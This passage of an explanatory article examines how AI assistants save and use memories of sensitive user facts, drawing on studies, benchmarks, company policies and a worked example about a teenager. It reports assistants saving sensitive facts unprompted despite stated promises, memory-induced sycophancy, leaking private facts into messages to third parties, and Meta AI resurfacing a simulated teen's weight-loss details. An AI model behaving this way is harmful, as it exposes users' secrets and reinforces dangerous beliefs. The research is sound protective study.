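Most memories were faithful to what the user had written, but GPT-4o rated 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of these probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. Others inferred too much. For example, ChatGPT saved that a user likes Nirvana after the user asked for "bands like Nirvana". A similar inference would be much worse if a student asked about bisexuality for a school essay and the assistant saved that the student is bisexual.

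Garimella examined 12,112 memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. GPT-5 labelled the memories, and Garimella calls the work a first pass that took a few hours and may contain errors. About 65% of the memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. But 205 users, more than one in four, had memories with identifying information about other people, such as children's names and ages, a spouse's employer or an ex-partner's behaviour.

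Garimella puts the share of "highly sensitive" memories at 0.7%, a tenth of the 7% that Dash and colleagues report for special category data. The figures differ mainly because they count different things. The 7% includes any mention of health, religion or politics, so a memory that a user has rheumatoid arthritis counts. The 0.7% covers only passwords, financial accounts, medical records and signs of serious trouble such as addiction, domestic violence or a mental-health crisis, so a plain mention of arthritis might not qualify. Garimella gives no figure for special category data as a whole, so the two samples can't be compared directly.

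Even the narrow group contains very private details. Garimella found 23 memories with medical records, including fertility treatments and a list of six drugs, most with doses. An antidepressant and a sedative were on the list. Both studies looked at individual saved memories, not at the memory summary that ChatGPT now updates in the background, which could contain more such details or fewer.

### What the companies say they save

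In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which announced the memory feature, OpenAI promised to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Dash and colleagues found a similar statement on OpenAI's help page on January 23, 2026.

ChatGPT does not seem to have kept to this. About 140 of the 2,050 memories (seven per cent) were labelled as sensitive, but Dash and colleagues found only 84 requests to save anything. Even if every request had been about a sensitive fact, ChatGPT would have saved dozens of other sensitive facts without being asked, unless the labels were badly wrong.

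By October 2026, OpenAI had removed the promise from its help page. The page now warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it, and suggests an unpersonalised temporary chat for anything they don't want remembered. This describes the product more accurately, but it makes users responsible for deciding what should be remembered before they type, when they often don't know that a question about homework will turn into a conversation about their brother.

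Anthropic took the opposite approach in August 2026, when it made Claude leave sensitive topics out of memory by default. The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, a notice in the chat lets the user turn on saving for these topics. If the user does, a notice appears each time Claude saves something sensitive. Claude does not go back and save what it left out earlier, and it removes the sensitive items it has saved if the user turns the setting off again. Because one setting covers all these topics, a user who wants Claude to remember a gluten allergy (Anthropic's own example) also has to let it save facts about religion and politics.

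According to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Gemini aims not to make proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health, but will discuss it if the user asks. This safeguard is about how the data is used, so an assistant could follow it and still store every illness the user mentions.

### What forgetting costs

An assistant that saves nothing can hurt someone by forgetting an allergy. If a user has told it about a peanut allergy and later asks for a week of dinners, they may assume the suggestions take the allergy into account. Someone who has cooked from its suggestions for months may stop checking the ingredients.

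Drug interactions are a harder case. St John's wort, a herbal remedy sold without a prescription, can react dangerously with common antidepressants. An assistant that remembered Maya's medication could warn her if she asked about the remedy for low mood. But a stored list of medicines is often incomplete or out of date, and an assistant that relied on it could wrongly tell her that a combination was safe. Asking "Are you taking any other medicines?" whenever someone asks about a drug would protect people whether or not memory is on. Saving a medicine's name still helps if someone forgets to mention it, as long as the assistant also asks.

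When an assistant forgets what disabled users have told it, the main problem is the repetition that participants described to Taheri and colleagues. Reminding the assistant takes longer for people who type slowly because of their disability. One participant was pleased when an assistant remembered their body weight in a conversation about medication doses.

### Saving everything

The simplest policy is to save whatever might be useful and let users delete what they don't want. No filter can misread a mention of an allergy and drop it, and nobody has to predict which facts will matter. One participant interviewed by Taheri and colleagues wanted this policy, provided nobody else could get into their account.

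But few people go back and delete what an assistant has saved. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 15 adults to deal with information they wouldn't want an assistant to keep. Only three found the memory settings on their own. Seven typed a request to forget into the chat, and two deleted the conversation, which in many products leaves the saved memory in place.

Notes that are harmless on their own can also be revealing when combined. Garimella gives the example of a user from Berlin who is a senior data engineer at the software company SAP and has a pregnant wife called Maria. With those facts, someone could probably identify this user in a couple of LinkedIn searches. Among users with at least three memories, GPT-5 rated 83% at medium risk of being identified this way and 2% at high risk.

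Saving more notes would probably also raise the share that contain sensitive content. Dash and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate ChatGPT's memory writing and had them write a note for every message, whereas ChatGPT had written one for about every eleven messages. The share rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

Saving everything about users' health has a real benefit but keeps far more than necessary. Saving everything about their sexuality would put a secret in the same list as a favourite film, and saving everything about their families would build up records about people who have never used the assistant.

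### Barring whole categories

A company can instead decide that its assistant will never save certain kinds of information, or won't save them by default. Users can understand such a rule without reading each note, and it works even when they are too upset to think about settings. Some of the people Xu and colleagues surveyed had been distressed, short of sleep or drunk when they told an assistant more than they intended.

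The survey collected 179 incidents from 146 American adults who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. The researchers sorted the incidents into 15 categories, which included health, finances, sexuality and family, but also harsh judgements of oneself, emotional vulnerability, conflicts with friends or colleagues, and traumatic events. Anthropic's list of excluded topics does not name most of these. Preferences sometimes differed within a single subject. For example, a user might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are secretly looking for another job. Because everyone in the survey had already wanted something forgotten, the results can help identify kinds of information a rule might miss, but not how many users would want each kind excluded.

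Xu and colleagues then built FENCE, a tool that lets users choose which of the 15 categories to keep out of memory. All are switched on by default. If a message falls into a chosen category, the whole conversation stays out of memory and disappears from the chat list after 24 hours, unless the user changes this. In a test with 15 people, 12 found it easier to understand what FENCE would remember than what ordinary memory controls would. Users also rated FENCE as more trustworthy, but it did not clearly reduce mental effort. The sessions lasted about an hour and used an invented scenario, so no participant went months without a memory they needed.

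A category rule depends on how accurately software labels each message. On a test set of 1,300 messages, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94% of the category labels that most of the researchers had agreed on, but about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. The smaller model inside FENCE found 82%. The researchers themselves sometimes disagreed, for example about whether a severe injury at work counted as a traumatic event.

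Correct labels can also lead to bad results. One participant noted that a novelist would want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past. Others objected to losing all of a long conversation over one private remark. Xu and colleagues give the example of an allergy, which a user may want saved even if other health information is kept out.

An assistant that saves a man's mention of his wife as an ordinary family detail, but drops another man's mention of his husband as sensitive information about sexuality, treats the two men unequally. A fair rule would save both partners' names or neither. A ban on saving family facts is easier to defend than a ban on saving facts about sexuality, because the relatives never agreed to be recorded. But a total ban would also prevent the assistant from remembering that a user has a baby, a fact that could change its advice on sleep, travel or work.

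### Saving only on request

Under this policy, the assistant writes a note only when the user says something like "remember this". The user then knows the note exists and has a reason for wanting it. The policy also comes closest to the explicit consent that European law usually requires for sensitive facts. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes this kind of control. Users can enter facts in the settings, for example that they don't own a car, or ask Gemini in a chat to save them. Users under 18 can't use the feature.

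If a company applied the rule to everything, its assistant would save almost nothing, since users had asked for at most a few per cent of the notes in both studies of ChatGPT. Most people would have no reason to request a note about how they like their answers formatted, even if it would help them. The rule makes more sense if it applies only to sensitive facts, because a user who is tired of explaining their disability has a strong reason to ask.

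The main weakness of saving facts only on request is that people may not realise they need to ask. Someone who mentions a nut allergy could assume that the assistant will remember it, as a friend would. The assistant can tell them that it won't keep the fact unless they want it to. It also needs to recognise what counts as a request. A user who says "Remember I told you I was on antidepressants?" is asking about the past and has not agreed to a new note, even though they used the word "remember".

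Saving facts at the user's request works well for health because users often know which medical facts they keep repeating. It also works for sexuality, since someone who is openly gay can ask the assistant to remember their husband's name, and someone who isn't out can choose not to ask. It works less well for facts about relatives, because the user can't consent on their behalf.

### Asking first

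The assistant could also ask users whether to save a fact, which helps people who would never find the settings. A user who has just explained a peanut allergy can quickly say yes, and the assistant doesn't have to guess what they want.

However, frequent questions would become tiresome, and people may start agreeing without reading them. Taheri and colleagues discussed a control on individual messages with eight of their participants, and four rejected it. One said they couldn't predict when a fact would become relevant, and another said they wouldn't notice what the assistant saved anyway.

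*Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with 14 users of AI companions and other character-based products, including eight interviews specifically about memory. One of the eight wanted the assistant to ask before using a memory. Others cared more about being able to inspect, correct or delete memories. Nobody argued against being asked, but the sample is too small to show how common any of these preferences is.

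Guo and colleagues used the interviews to develop Reconsider, a set of instructions for choosing whether to ignore a remembered fact, use it quietly, mention it or ask first. They tested it on 80 invented scenarios with five models. Two AI judges preferred answers written with Reconsider to those written without it, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. No companion users judged the answers, so we don't know whether they would agree.

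*Reconsider* requires that a permission question be easy to decline and not reveal the private fact. The second requirement seems to conflict with informed consent, because users need to know what they are agreeing to. The assistant can resolve most of this conflict by asking in the same conversation, right after it has helped, when the fact is already on the screen and naming it reveals nothing more. If it asks a week later, the question could appear while a parent or classmate is looking.

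People may also misunderstand what they have agreed to. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (Tonni, 2026) examined previews that illustrate a memory rule with one use it allows and one it blocks. In the main example, someone buys a desk for a temporary workspace. The rule can allow or forbid the assistant to mention the purchase when asked. It can also let the purchase affect recommendations for any task, for the same task only, or not at all, which gives six possible rules. For the rule that Tonni treated as the intended one, 39 previews were possible. In 36 of them, the blocked example was a use that all six rules would block, so it could not help the user tell which rule they had chosen.

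Two yes-or-no examples can produce only four patterns of answers, too few to tell six rules apart. Three well-chosen examples are enough. In a pilot, 20 of the researchers' friends and classmates chose a rule, saw one of the weak previews and predicted what their rule would do in two situations. Ten were wrong or unsure about at least one situation, and none of those ten said the results matched what they wanted. The pilot had no comparison group, so it doesn't establish that better previews would help.

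An assistant that asks whether to save a medication should therefore choose its examples carefully. It could explain that it would use the drug's name for a question about painkillers but not for one about school stress. The user would learn much less about the rule from a promise never to tell strangers. Asking whether to save a teenager's sexuality does some harm even when the question is well worded, since it suggests to a nervous teenager that the company wants a record. When the information is about a relative's illness, the user is the wrong person to ask, because the illness is the relative's.

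### Saving a vaguer version

An assistant can often save what a user needs without saving why. Taheri and colleagues asked twelve people whether they had told an assistant about their disability, and six first described something other than a diagnosis. One had told ChatGPT that they used a wheelchair but never named their condition. Another would mention a screen reader, software that reads text aloud, or ask the assistant to avoid unnecessary asterisks. An assistant could save "Suggest step-free places" or "Avoid decorative punctuation" and give these two users most of the benefit of memory.

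A note about what a user cannot do can be more useful than a diagnosis. One participant told an assistant that they had spinal muscular atrophy, expecting it to know that they could not stand, but it later warned them not to stand up too quickly. A note saying "Cannot stand" would have been clearer, though an assistant can ignore that too.

A vague note is dangerous if it leaves out something essential. "Prefers gluten-free food" is the wrong note for someone with coeliac disease, who can become ill from small amounts of gluten. "Needs food with no gluten, including traces" omits the diagnosis but makes clear how strict the diet must be. To check for drug interactions, the assistant needs the exact name of the medicine.

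Software can already do some of this rewriting. Dash and colleagues built a tool that turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, the researchers judged that nearly all the rewritten messages revealed less about the user, and that roughly nine in ten still led to a useful answer. The tool changes the message before ChatGPT receives it, but a company could apply the same idea to its assistant's notes.

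Sexuality is much harder to describe vaguely. "Has something she hasn't told her parents" would leave out the word "bisexual" but make a parent who read it more curious. The assistant can use neutral words such as "partner" with every user until they specify otherwise, which doesn't require a note about anyone. Family trouble is easier to describe vaguely, because "Home is stressful at the moment" is usually enough.

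### Saving with an expiry date

Some facts are useful for a while and then become misleading. One companion user told Guo and colleagues that an assistant should preferably not keep a passing mood, but that one week would be enough if it had to. Another complained that a companion was still bringing up a cold from weeks earlier. Taheri and colleagues interviewed someone who wanted an assistant to forget a project once it was finished, and suggested a general limit of a year.

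Anthropic already has a form of expiry for some business customers. If an organisation with the newer version of Claude sets a retention period that covers chats, Claude deletes memory entries outside projects once they have gone that long without an update. Each update restarts the period, so a fact that keeps coming up can remain much longer.

A single time limit doesn't suit every health fact. A note that a user has been blind from birth doesn't need to expire, and silently deleting a note about a nut allergy could be worse than never saving it, because the user has come to rely on it. For facts like these, the assistant should ask whether the note is still correct and keep it until the user answers. A note about a course of antibiotics can expire without the assistant asking.

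An expiry date works well for notes about family crises, since a stay in hospital or rehab usually ends. It does little to protect a secret about sexuality, because someone could read the note on the day the assistant writes it.

### What to save about Maya

A sensible policy combines these options. The assistant can save ordinary preferences automatically, but it should save a sensitive fact only if the user wants it saved, and in the least revealing wording that is still useful. The table applies this policy to four facts about Maya, assuming that memory is lawfully on. Her self-harm needs separate rules because her life may be in danger.

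| Fact | Without a request | If Maya asks | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes medication for depression | Save nothing | Save the drug's name and the date, for questions about medicines | Ask after three months whether it is still correct |
| Is bisexual | Save nothing, including hints | Explain who could see it, then save only the wording she chooses | Until she removes it, with a reminder after three months |
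| Has a brother in rehab | Save nothing | Save "Home is stressful at the moment" | 30 days |
| Likes diagrams | Save "Likes diagrams in explanations" | The same | No fixed limit |

No study has tested these time limits. They are judgements about how quickly each fact is likely to change, and a company should adjust them if users find them too short or too long.

For Maya's medication, the assistant should first rely on asking anyone with a question about a medicine what else they take, which requires no memory. This gives her much of the protection that a saved note would, without a record of her depression. If she still wants the medication's name saved so that she doesn't have to spell it each time, the assistant should save the name but not the diagnosis. Even the name hints at the diagnosis, which is a reason not to save it from a passing mention. Dating the note lets the assistant check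 whether she has since changed or stopped her treatment.

Saving her sexuality offers the least benefit for the risk. She can mention it again in one sentence when she wants dating advice, but if her parents learn of it from her phone, that can't be undone. Unless the note records that her parents don't know, the assistant might mention her sexuality in a message it drafts to them, but recording that would make the note more harmful if they read it. The assistant should not suggest that she save it, and should not save a girlfriend's name that would reveal it. If she clearly asks the assistant to save it, refusing would treat her orientation as shameful, so the assistant should tell her that someone with her unlocked phone could see the note or ask the assistant about it, and let her decide.

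The useful part of what Maya says about her brother is that she may be under strain, which is a fact about her. If she asks the assistant to remember what is happening at home, it can offer the shorter note and explain why the note leaves her brother out. That note would be enough for the assistant to suggest a lighter revision plan. If she later wants advice about visiting him, she can explain the situation again, which may well have changed by then.

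The assistant can save the note about diagrams automatically, but the wording still matters. "Likes diagrams in explanations" records what Maya said, while "struggles with reading" would be a guess that might lead the assistant to give her easier texts. One AI companion user told Guo and colleagues that an assistant kept treating them as introverted, although they were sometimes outgoing. A careless note about how Maya learns could similarly keep affecting how the assistant treats her.

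## Deciding when a remembered fact may be used

Suppose Maya has asked the assistant to save the name of her antidepressant, and the note is accurate and up to date. The assistant would be right to use it if she asked about St John's wort, but wrong to include it in a letter to an employer. The recipient and purpose are different in the letter, and both matter under contextual integrity. Nobody can foresee every such change when the assistant saves a fact, so the assistant has to decide whether to use it each time it answers or acts.

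A fact can also influence an answer without appearing in it. An assistant that remembers a nut allergy can leave nuts out of a recipe without mentioning the allergy. A rule about use therefore has to cover both which facts may shape an answer and which may appear in it.

### Why advice needs context

The same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that anyone might ask, such as how to manage debt. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, for example a low income, a chronic illness and little support.

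Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on the likelihood and severity of any harm and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. Without the profiles, the answers scored about 5, which counts as safe. With the profiles, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients. For clients with low vulnerability, the scores stayed at 5 or rose towards 6.

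The researchers then added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question, so the model giving the advice had them too. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score o3 gave without the profile. Adding the facts professionals considered most relevant and adding those users said they would be most likely to mention did not produce significantly different results, probably because the two lists overlapped heavily.

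No human experts checked o3's scores, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The study also put the facts in the question and did not test memory. A product that adds saved notes to the prompt would give the model much the same text, so a similar gain is plausible. But the gain was modest, and it came from a few facts chosen because they were relevant to the question. A real memory also contains many irrelevant facts.

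### Facts that leak between subjects

Pulipaka and colleagues built PersistBench to measure what models do with such a mixture. It has 500 samples, each with a question and a list of 4 to 16 remembered facts. In 200 samples, facts from one part of the user's life could leak into a question about another. Another 200 test memory-induced sycophancy, in which a remembered belief or trait leads the model to agree with the user when it should answer objectively. In the remaining 100, a good answer requires the remembered facts.

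Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage between subjects, 97% for sycophancy, and 16.5% for the samples that required memory.

The researchers searched for samples that would make models fail, so these figures don't mean that assistants misuse memory in half of all conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a set of memories and a question, three other models answered, and a judge model scored how badly they failed. The researchers then concentrated on variations of the samples that caused the worst failures. They kept the samples that also made three further models fail, and human reviewers removed unrealistic ones. Of the 875 leakage samples the search produced, 200 remain. In a check with five models, filtering with the three further models raised the leakage rate by about 15 percentage points on its own.

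The scoring also raises the rates, because a model fails a sample if any one of three answers fails. With a single answer per sample, the median failure rate is 28% for leakage and 87% for sycophancy. PersistBench is therefore useful for comparing models and remedies, but it can't show how often an ordinary user would encounter a failure.

The memories do cause most of the failures, though. When the researchers kept the questions but swapped in memories from other samples, the tested models' sycophancy rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. Leakage also fell sharply. With memory off, models still agreed too readily in about 30% of the sycophancy samples, so memory makes an existing weakness much worse.

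GPT-5.2 leaked facts in 4% of the samples, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B did so in 91%. Models that used relevant memories well did not always ignore the others. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2% of the samples that required memory but 87.5% of the sycophancy samples. GPT-4o leaked in only 13% of samples but failed to make full use of helpful memories in 53%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a company still needs to test for both kinds of error.

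Models commonly applied the user's own traits to another person in the question, such as a friend or relative, with a mean failure rate of 45% on samples of this kind. If Maya asked how to help a friend who sleeps badly, an assistant that remembered her depression might assume that the friend was depressed too.

Sycophancy could do more harm to a vulnerable user than mentioning an irrelevant remembered fact. If the assistant remembers that a teenager believes skipping meals is healthy, it may base its advice on that belief when it should challenge it.

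### Meta AI's memory of a simulated teenager

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, found something close to this when it tested Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Meta AI is open to users from the age of 13, and the testers used accounts modelled on teenagers. Common Sense Media has run such tests with a mental-health laboratory at Stanford Medicine, according to its Senate evidence, *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025).

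After a long conversation on many subjects, one tester exported what Meta AI had remembered. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* reproduces the list. The list includes the girl's falling weights, a total loss of nearly a quarter of her body weight, and her wish to lose more. It also includes that she no longer felt hungry and that someone thought she was too thin, but not that she loved her sister and liked history class. Each time the tester used the account, Meta AI brought up the harmful details again.

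The same record could have protected a real teenager, since rapid weight loss is a good reason to refuse a diet plan and suggest seeing a doctor. But the notes had no dates and kept the girl's own wording, so a dangerous target weight looked like any other goal. One of Meta's AI characters gave more weight-loss advice to a test account that reported the lowest of these weights. The published assessment contains one exported memory and no failure rate, so it shows that Meta AI could behave this way but not how often it did.

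Meta has since added several safeguards around the memory. In August 2025 it announced that its chatbots would stop discussing self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with teenagers and would direct them to professional help, The Decoder (2025) reported. That October it announced that it would let parents block AI characters and see what their children discussed with the characters, but not turn off the main assistant, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2026 Meta added alerts to parents about conversations on suicide or self-harm, Hutchinson reported in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (2026). In October 2026 it extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can see topics but not conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026).

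These measures probably make this less likely to happen again, because an assistant that won't discuss eating disorders has fewer occasions to save or repeat such details. But Meta does not appear to have announced a rule about what its assistant may remember about teenagers or when it may bring a detail up again. If a girl mentions that her weight is falling while asking about running, the assistant could still save that to memory.

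### Messages to other people

When an assistant wrongly includes a remembered fact in an email, it reveals the fact to someone else, whereas in a chat the user may be the only one who sees it. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models make this mistake when they write on a user's behalf.

The researchers invented ten adults with an average of 147 remembered facts each. They paired these facts with about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a bank loan or describing symptoms to an emergency room. Every task had a named recipient, and a fact could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. GPT-5 labelled the pairs from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, from those who guard their privacy closely to those who seldom worry about it. The researchers counted only pairs that received the same label from all three viewpoints, which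 left an average of about 7 facts that a message should include and 84 that it should not.

Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that a model includes. The violation rate is the share of facts that the model reveals at least once when it should withhold them, across five attempts at every task.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
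| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-5's rate means that after all those tasks and attempts, the model had revealed about a quarter of the facts to someone who should not have received them, not that a quarter of its messages leaked something. With one attempt per task, its rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40.

This growth is what one would expect from small, repeated risks. If *p* is the chance that a single message reveals a fact, and each message is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* messages reveals it is

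1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fact with a 1% chance of leaking in any one message has about a 33% chance of leaking at least once over 40 messages. GPT-5 also leaked different facts when given the same prompt again, so a user who finds nothing wrong in one draft can't assume that the next will be safe.

Some leaks were clearly out of place. One message disclosed a divorce case number to an employer's benefits office, and another disclosed a higher dose of blood-pressure medicine to a university's financial aid office. But models also made mistakes with facts on the relevant subject. When GPT-5 wrote to the financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed and revealed 14% of those it should have withheld.

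The judge model in *CIMemories* counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it explicitly and in full, so the violation rates miss leaks through hints, partial details or changes of tone.

A harmless preference can be out of place in a message to someone else. For example, a user who likes jokes in chats may not want one in a letter to a court. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that even leading models struggled to apply remembered preferences only when they suited a message to a third party. The models that followed preferences most closely were also more likely to apply them where they didn't belong.

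### Rules and filters for relevance

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to use a remembered fact only when it is relevant. Pulipaka and colleagues tried several sets of instructions on five models. When they told the models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary, leakage and sycophancy fell, but the models also made less use of helpful memories. Instructions that a program had repeatedly revised after examining the models' mistakes achieved a better balance. Under these instructions, the model had to distinguish directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant memories, and never treat the user's beliefs as facts.

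Mireshghallah and colleagues found a similar trade-off for messages to other people. When their instructions stressed privacy more, GPT-5 leaked fewer facts but also left out more of the facts the recipient needed.

A company can also filter the notes before the model receives them. A common method converts the question and each note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and passes on only the notes whose numbers are close enough to the question's. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the required similarity from 0% to 60%, average leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the failure rate on samples that required memory rose from 20% to 97%.

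A filter like this can miss a relevant fact that has little in common with the wording of the question, such as "Allergic to peanuts" when the user asks "What should I bring to the picnic?" Using a second language model to choose the notes worked better. Average leakage fell from 50% to 31%, while failures on the samples that required memory rose only from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, perhaps because a user's belief about a subject is relevant to a question on that subject, even if the belief is wrong.

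Missing a single note about a serious allergy could endanger the user, so a company should not rely on a general relevance filter to find such notes. It could instead have the assistant check for saved allergies before every answer about food.

### Memory divided by subject

Grouping the notes is less drastic than removing them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to sort each user's notes under headings such as health, education, finance and romantic life. The assistant still receives every note, but in labelled groups instead of one long list. The researchers tested this on PersistBench with seven models.

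With eleven fixed headings, leakage fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points. When the sorting model could add its own headings, such as "family", leakage fell by 8.8 points, and failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. Dividing the headings into subheadings reduced leakage by only 4.2 points. Sycophancy stayed at about 95% under all these arrangements.

This improvement requires no change to the model or the notes. But average leakage started at 56%, so most of it remained. The method also works poorly for facts that belong under more than one heading. Maya's brother's stay in rehab concerns both health and family, and wherever the software files it, the model may connect it with the other subject. Headings also don't separate facts within a subject. If Maya asks about food, her medication and her self-harm would both be under "health", and the model could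 not tell from the headings that at most one of them is relevant to her question.

### Training models to leave facts out

A more ambitious remedy is to train the model itself. *It Takes Two* (2026) starts from a precise definition of the desired behaviour:

π(· | A, D, T) = π(· | A, T)

Here T is the task, A is the set of facts the task needs, and D is the set of facts that should not affect it. π stands for the probabilities the model gives to all its possible answers. The equation requires these probabilities to stay the same whether or not the model has received D, so D should not change even the tone of an answer. This is stricter than the test in *CIMemories*, which a model can pass by not stating such facts.

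Training a model directly towards this equation made it leave out useful facts as well. The researchers therefore developed a method with two goals. The model first writes reasons why each allowed fact helps with the task and why each disallowed fact should stay out. One copy of the model then reads the reasons for sharing, and another reads the reasons for withholding. These copies serve as teachers for the model in training, which has to answer without seeing the reasons. Training reduces

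λ · KL(π ‖ π₁) + (1 − λ) · KL(π ‖ π₂)

where π₁ and π₂ are the two teachers' probabilities, and KL measures how far the model's own probabilities are from a teacher's. The weight λ determines which teacher counts for more, and a value of 0.5 gave the best balance. The model learns to prefer answers that both teachers consider likely, meaning answers that are useful and also discreet.

This training reduced Qwen3-4B-Instruct's violation rate on *CIMemories* from about 26% to under 5% after 48 tasks. On a separate set of invented tasks, the share of answers that included what was needed and nothing forbidden rose from 36% to 55%, a large gain, but 45% of answers still failed. The training data also came with a label for every fact, whereas a company would have to decide for itself which facts belong in a letter to a landlord. The researchers tested only small models, so the effect on the much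 larger models behind commercial assistants is unknown.

Training can also make models less discreet. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same models on 3,000 examples of ordinary office help. In one set of examples, the assistant used any available information without asking the user. In the other, it asked before using emails, files or other information from elsewhere. On a test of appropriate disclosure, the first version's accuracy fell by an average of 70% relative to the original model, while the second version's fell by less than 1.5%.

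Training on emotionally supportive conversations also reduced accuracy on the same test by 20% to 24% in two OpenAI models. The models' scores on a standard safety test hardly changed, so a company that ran only that test would have missed the problem. Training an assistant to be warm and attentive to vulnerable users could make it more likely to repeat what they confide.

### Silent use, open mention and asking first

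If a fact is relevant, the assistant still has to choose whether to mention it. It can use the fact silently, letting it shape the answer without appearing in it. Silent use keeps private details off the screen and spares users from hearing about their illness whenever they ask for help. It works well when the fact only rules out some options and a mistake would do little harm, as when an assistant suggests step-free cafés to someone who uses a wheelchair.

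When an assistant uses a remembered fact without saying so, it is hard for the user to notice or correct. If an assistant remembers that a user has depression and quietly steers her towards less demanding courses, she may never learn why, or have the chance to say that the note is out of date. When a remembered fact changes advice about health, money or another serious matter, the assistant should normally mention the fact so that the user can correct it.

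Mentioning a remembered fact openly is safest when only the user will read the answer, but the assistant can't be sure of that, because people show their screens to others and copy answers into emails. A sensible default is to leave sensitive facts out of any text meant for someone else unless the user asks for them in the current conversation, even if the user once asked the assistant to remember them.

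The assistant can also ask before it uses a fact. Goel and colleagues' results offer some support for this, because the models that had learned to ask kept nearly all of their discretion. The results don't show that users would understand the questions or answer them carefully. Asking makes most sense when a fact might matter and a wrong guess would be harmful. A question such as "Is there anything about your health I should take into account?" doesn't name the fact and lets the user decide what to raise.

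### Three requests from Maya

Suppose Maya asks for a diet plan, help with a job application and a birthday message to her mother. At her request, the assistant has saved her medication, her sexuality and the note "Home is stressful at the moment", which does not mention her brother. Her self-harm is recorded only in the chat history. In the table, "shape" means a fact may influence the answer, and "appear" means the answer may mention it.

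| Fact | Diet plan | Job application | Birthday message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes medication for depression | Shape and appear, if the plan involves a supplement or medicine | Neither | Neither |
| Is bisexual | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Cut herself last spring | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Home is stressful | Shape | Neither | Shape |
| Likes diagrams | Shape | Shape the advice to Maya, but not the letter | Neither |

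Maya saved her medication for questions about medicines, so the assistant should not use it when listing meals. If she wants to add a supplement to the meal plan, the assistant should check it against the drug, name the drug openly, and ask whether she still takes it. If she then asks for a copy of the plan to put on the fridge, the assistant should leave the drug's name off it. The assistant can use the note about home to suggest quicker meals without mentioning the note.

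The assistant should be careful with any 16-year-old who asks for a diet plan, whether or not it remembers a history of self-harm like Maya's. It can ask what the plan is for, avoid strict calorie limits and suggest a doctor if she wants to lose weight. That gives her most of the protection without bringing up last spring. Signs of present danger need their own rules. If the assistant had a record of rapid weight loss like the one in the Meta AI test, it should use that record to refuse a weight-loss plan, and tell her why.

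The equation from *It Takes Two* provides a simple check for Maya's job application. The letter should be equally good, and make the same case for her, if someone deletes all the sensitive notes before the assistant writes it. The assistant should not suggest an easier job because of her depression, even if it never mentions the illness. If Maya needs a later shift because mornings are difficult, she can say so, and the letter can ask for the shift without giving a medical reason. Her liking for diagrams may affect how the assistant explains the structure of a good application to her, but it should not change the format of the letter.

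The birthday message carries the greatest risk, because it goes to one of the people Maya has not told. Keeping sensitive facts out of messages to others by default protects her here, without the assistant having to store another note that her parents don't know. The assistant should avoid hints as well as the word "bisexual", since a line such as "Thank you for loving me whoever I turn out to be" could make her mother wonder, though the judge in *CIMemories* would not count it as a leak. The assistant may use the note about home to avoid a joke about family chaos, but the message should still be cheerful. It also shouldn't add a comment under the draft saying that it left out her sexuality, since Maya might show her mother the message on her phone.

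## Remembering signs of suicide and self-harm

Maya's self-harm did not appear in any of those three answers, and the same policy would keep it out of ordinary memory. For most sensitive facts, forgetting means that the user has to repeat some things, and the assistant can prevent much of the harm by asking a question such as "Do you have any allergies?" But if an assistant forgets a sign that someone may be suicidal, it can give a dangerous answer to a question that looks harmless.

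Suppose a user writes on Tuesday night that everyone would be better off without them. On Thursday they open a new chat and ask how much of a common medicine is dangerous. A parent with a toddler could ask the same question and should get a plain answer. But because of Tuesday's message, the assistant should leave out the amount for this user, ask whether they are safe, and offer a crisis line. It can do this only if it has kept some record of that message.

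### What the lawsuits allege

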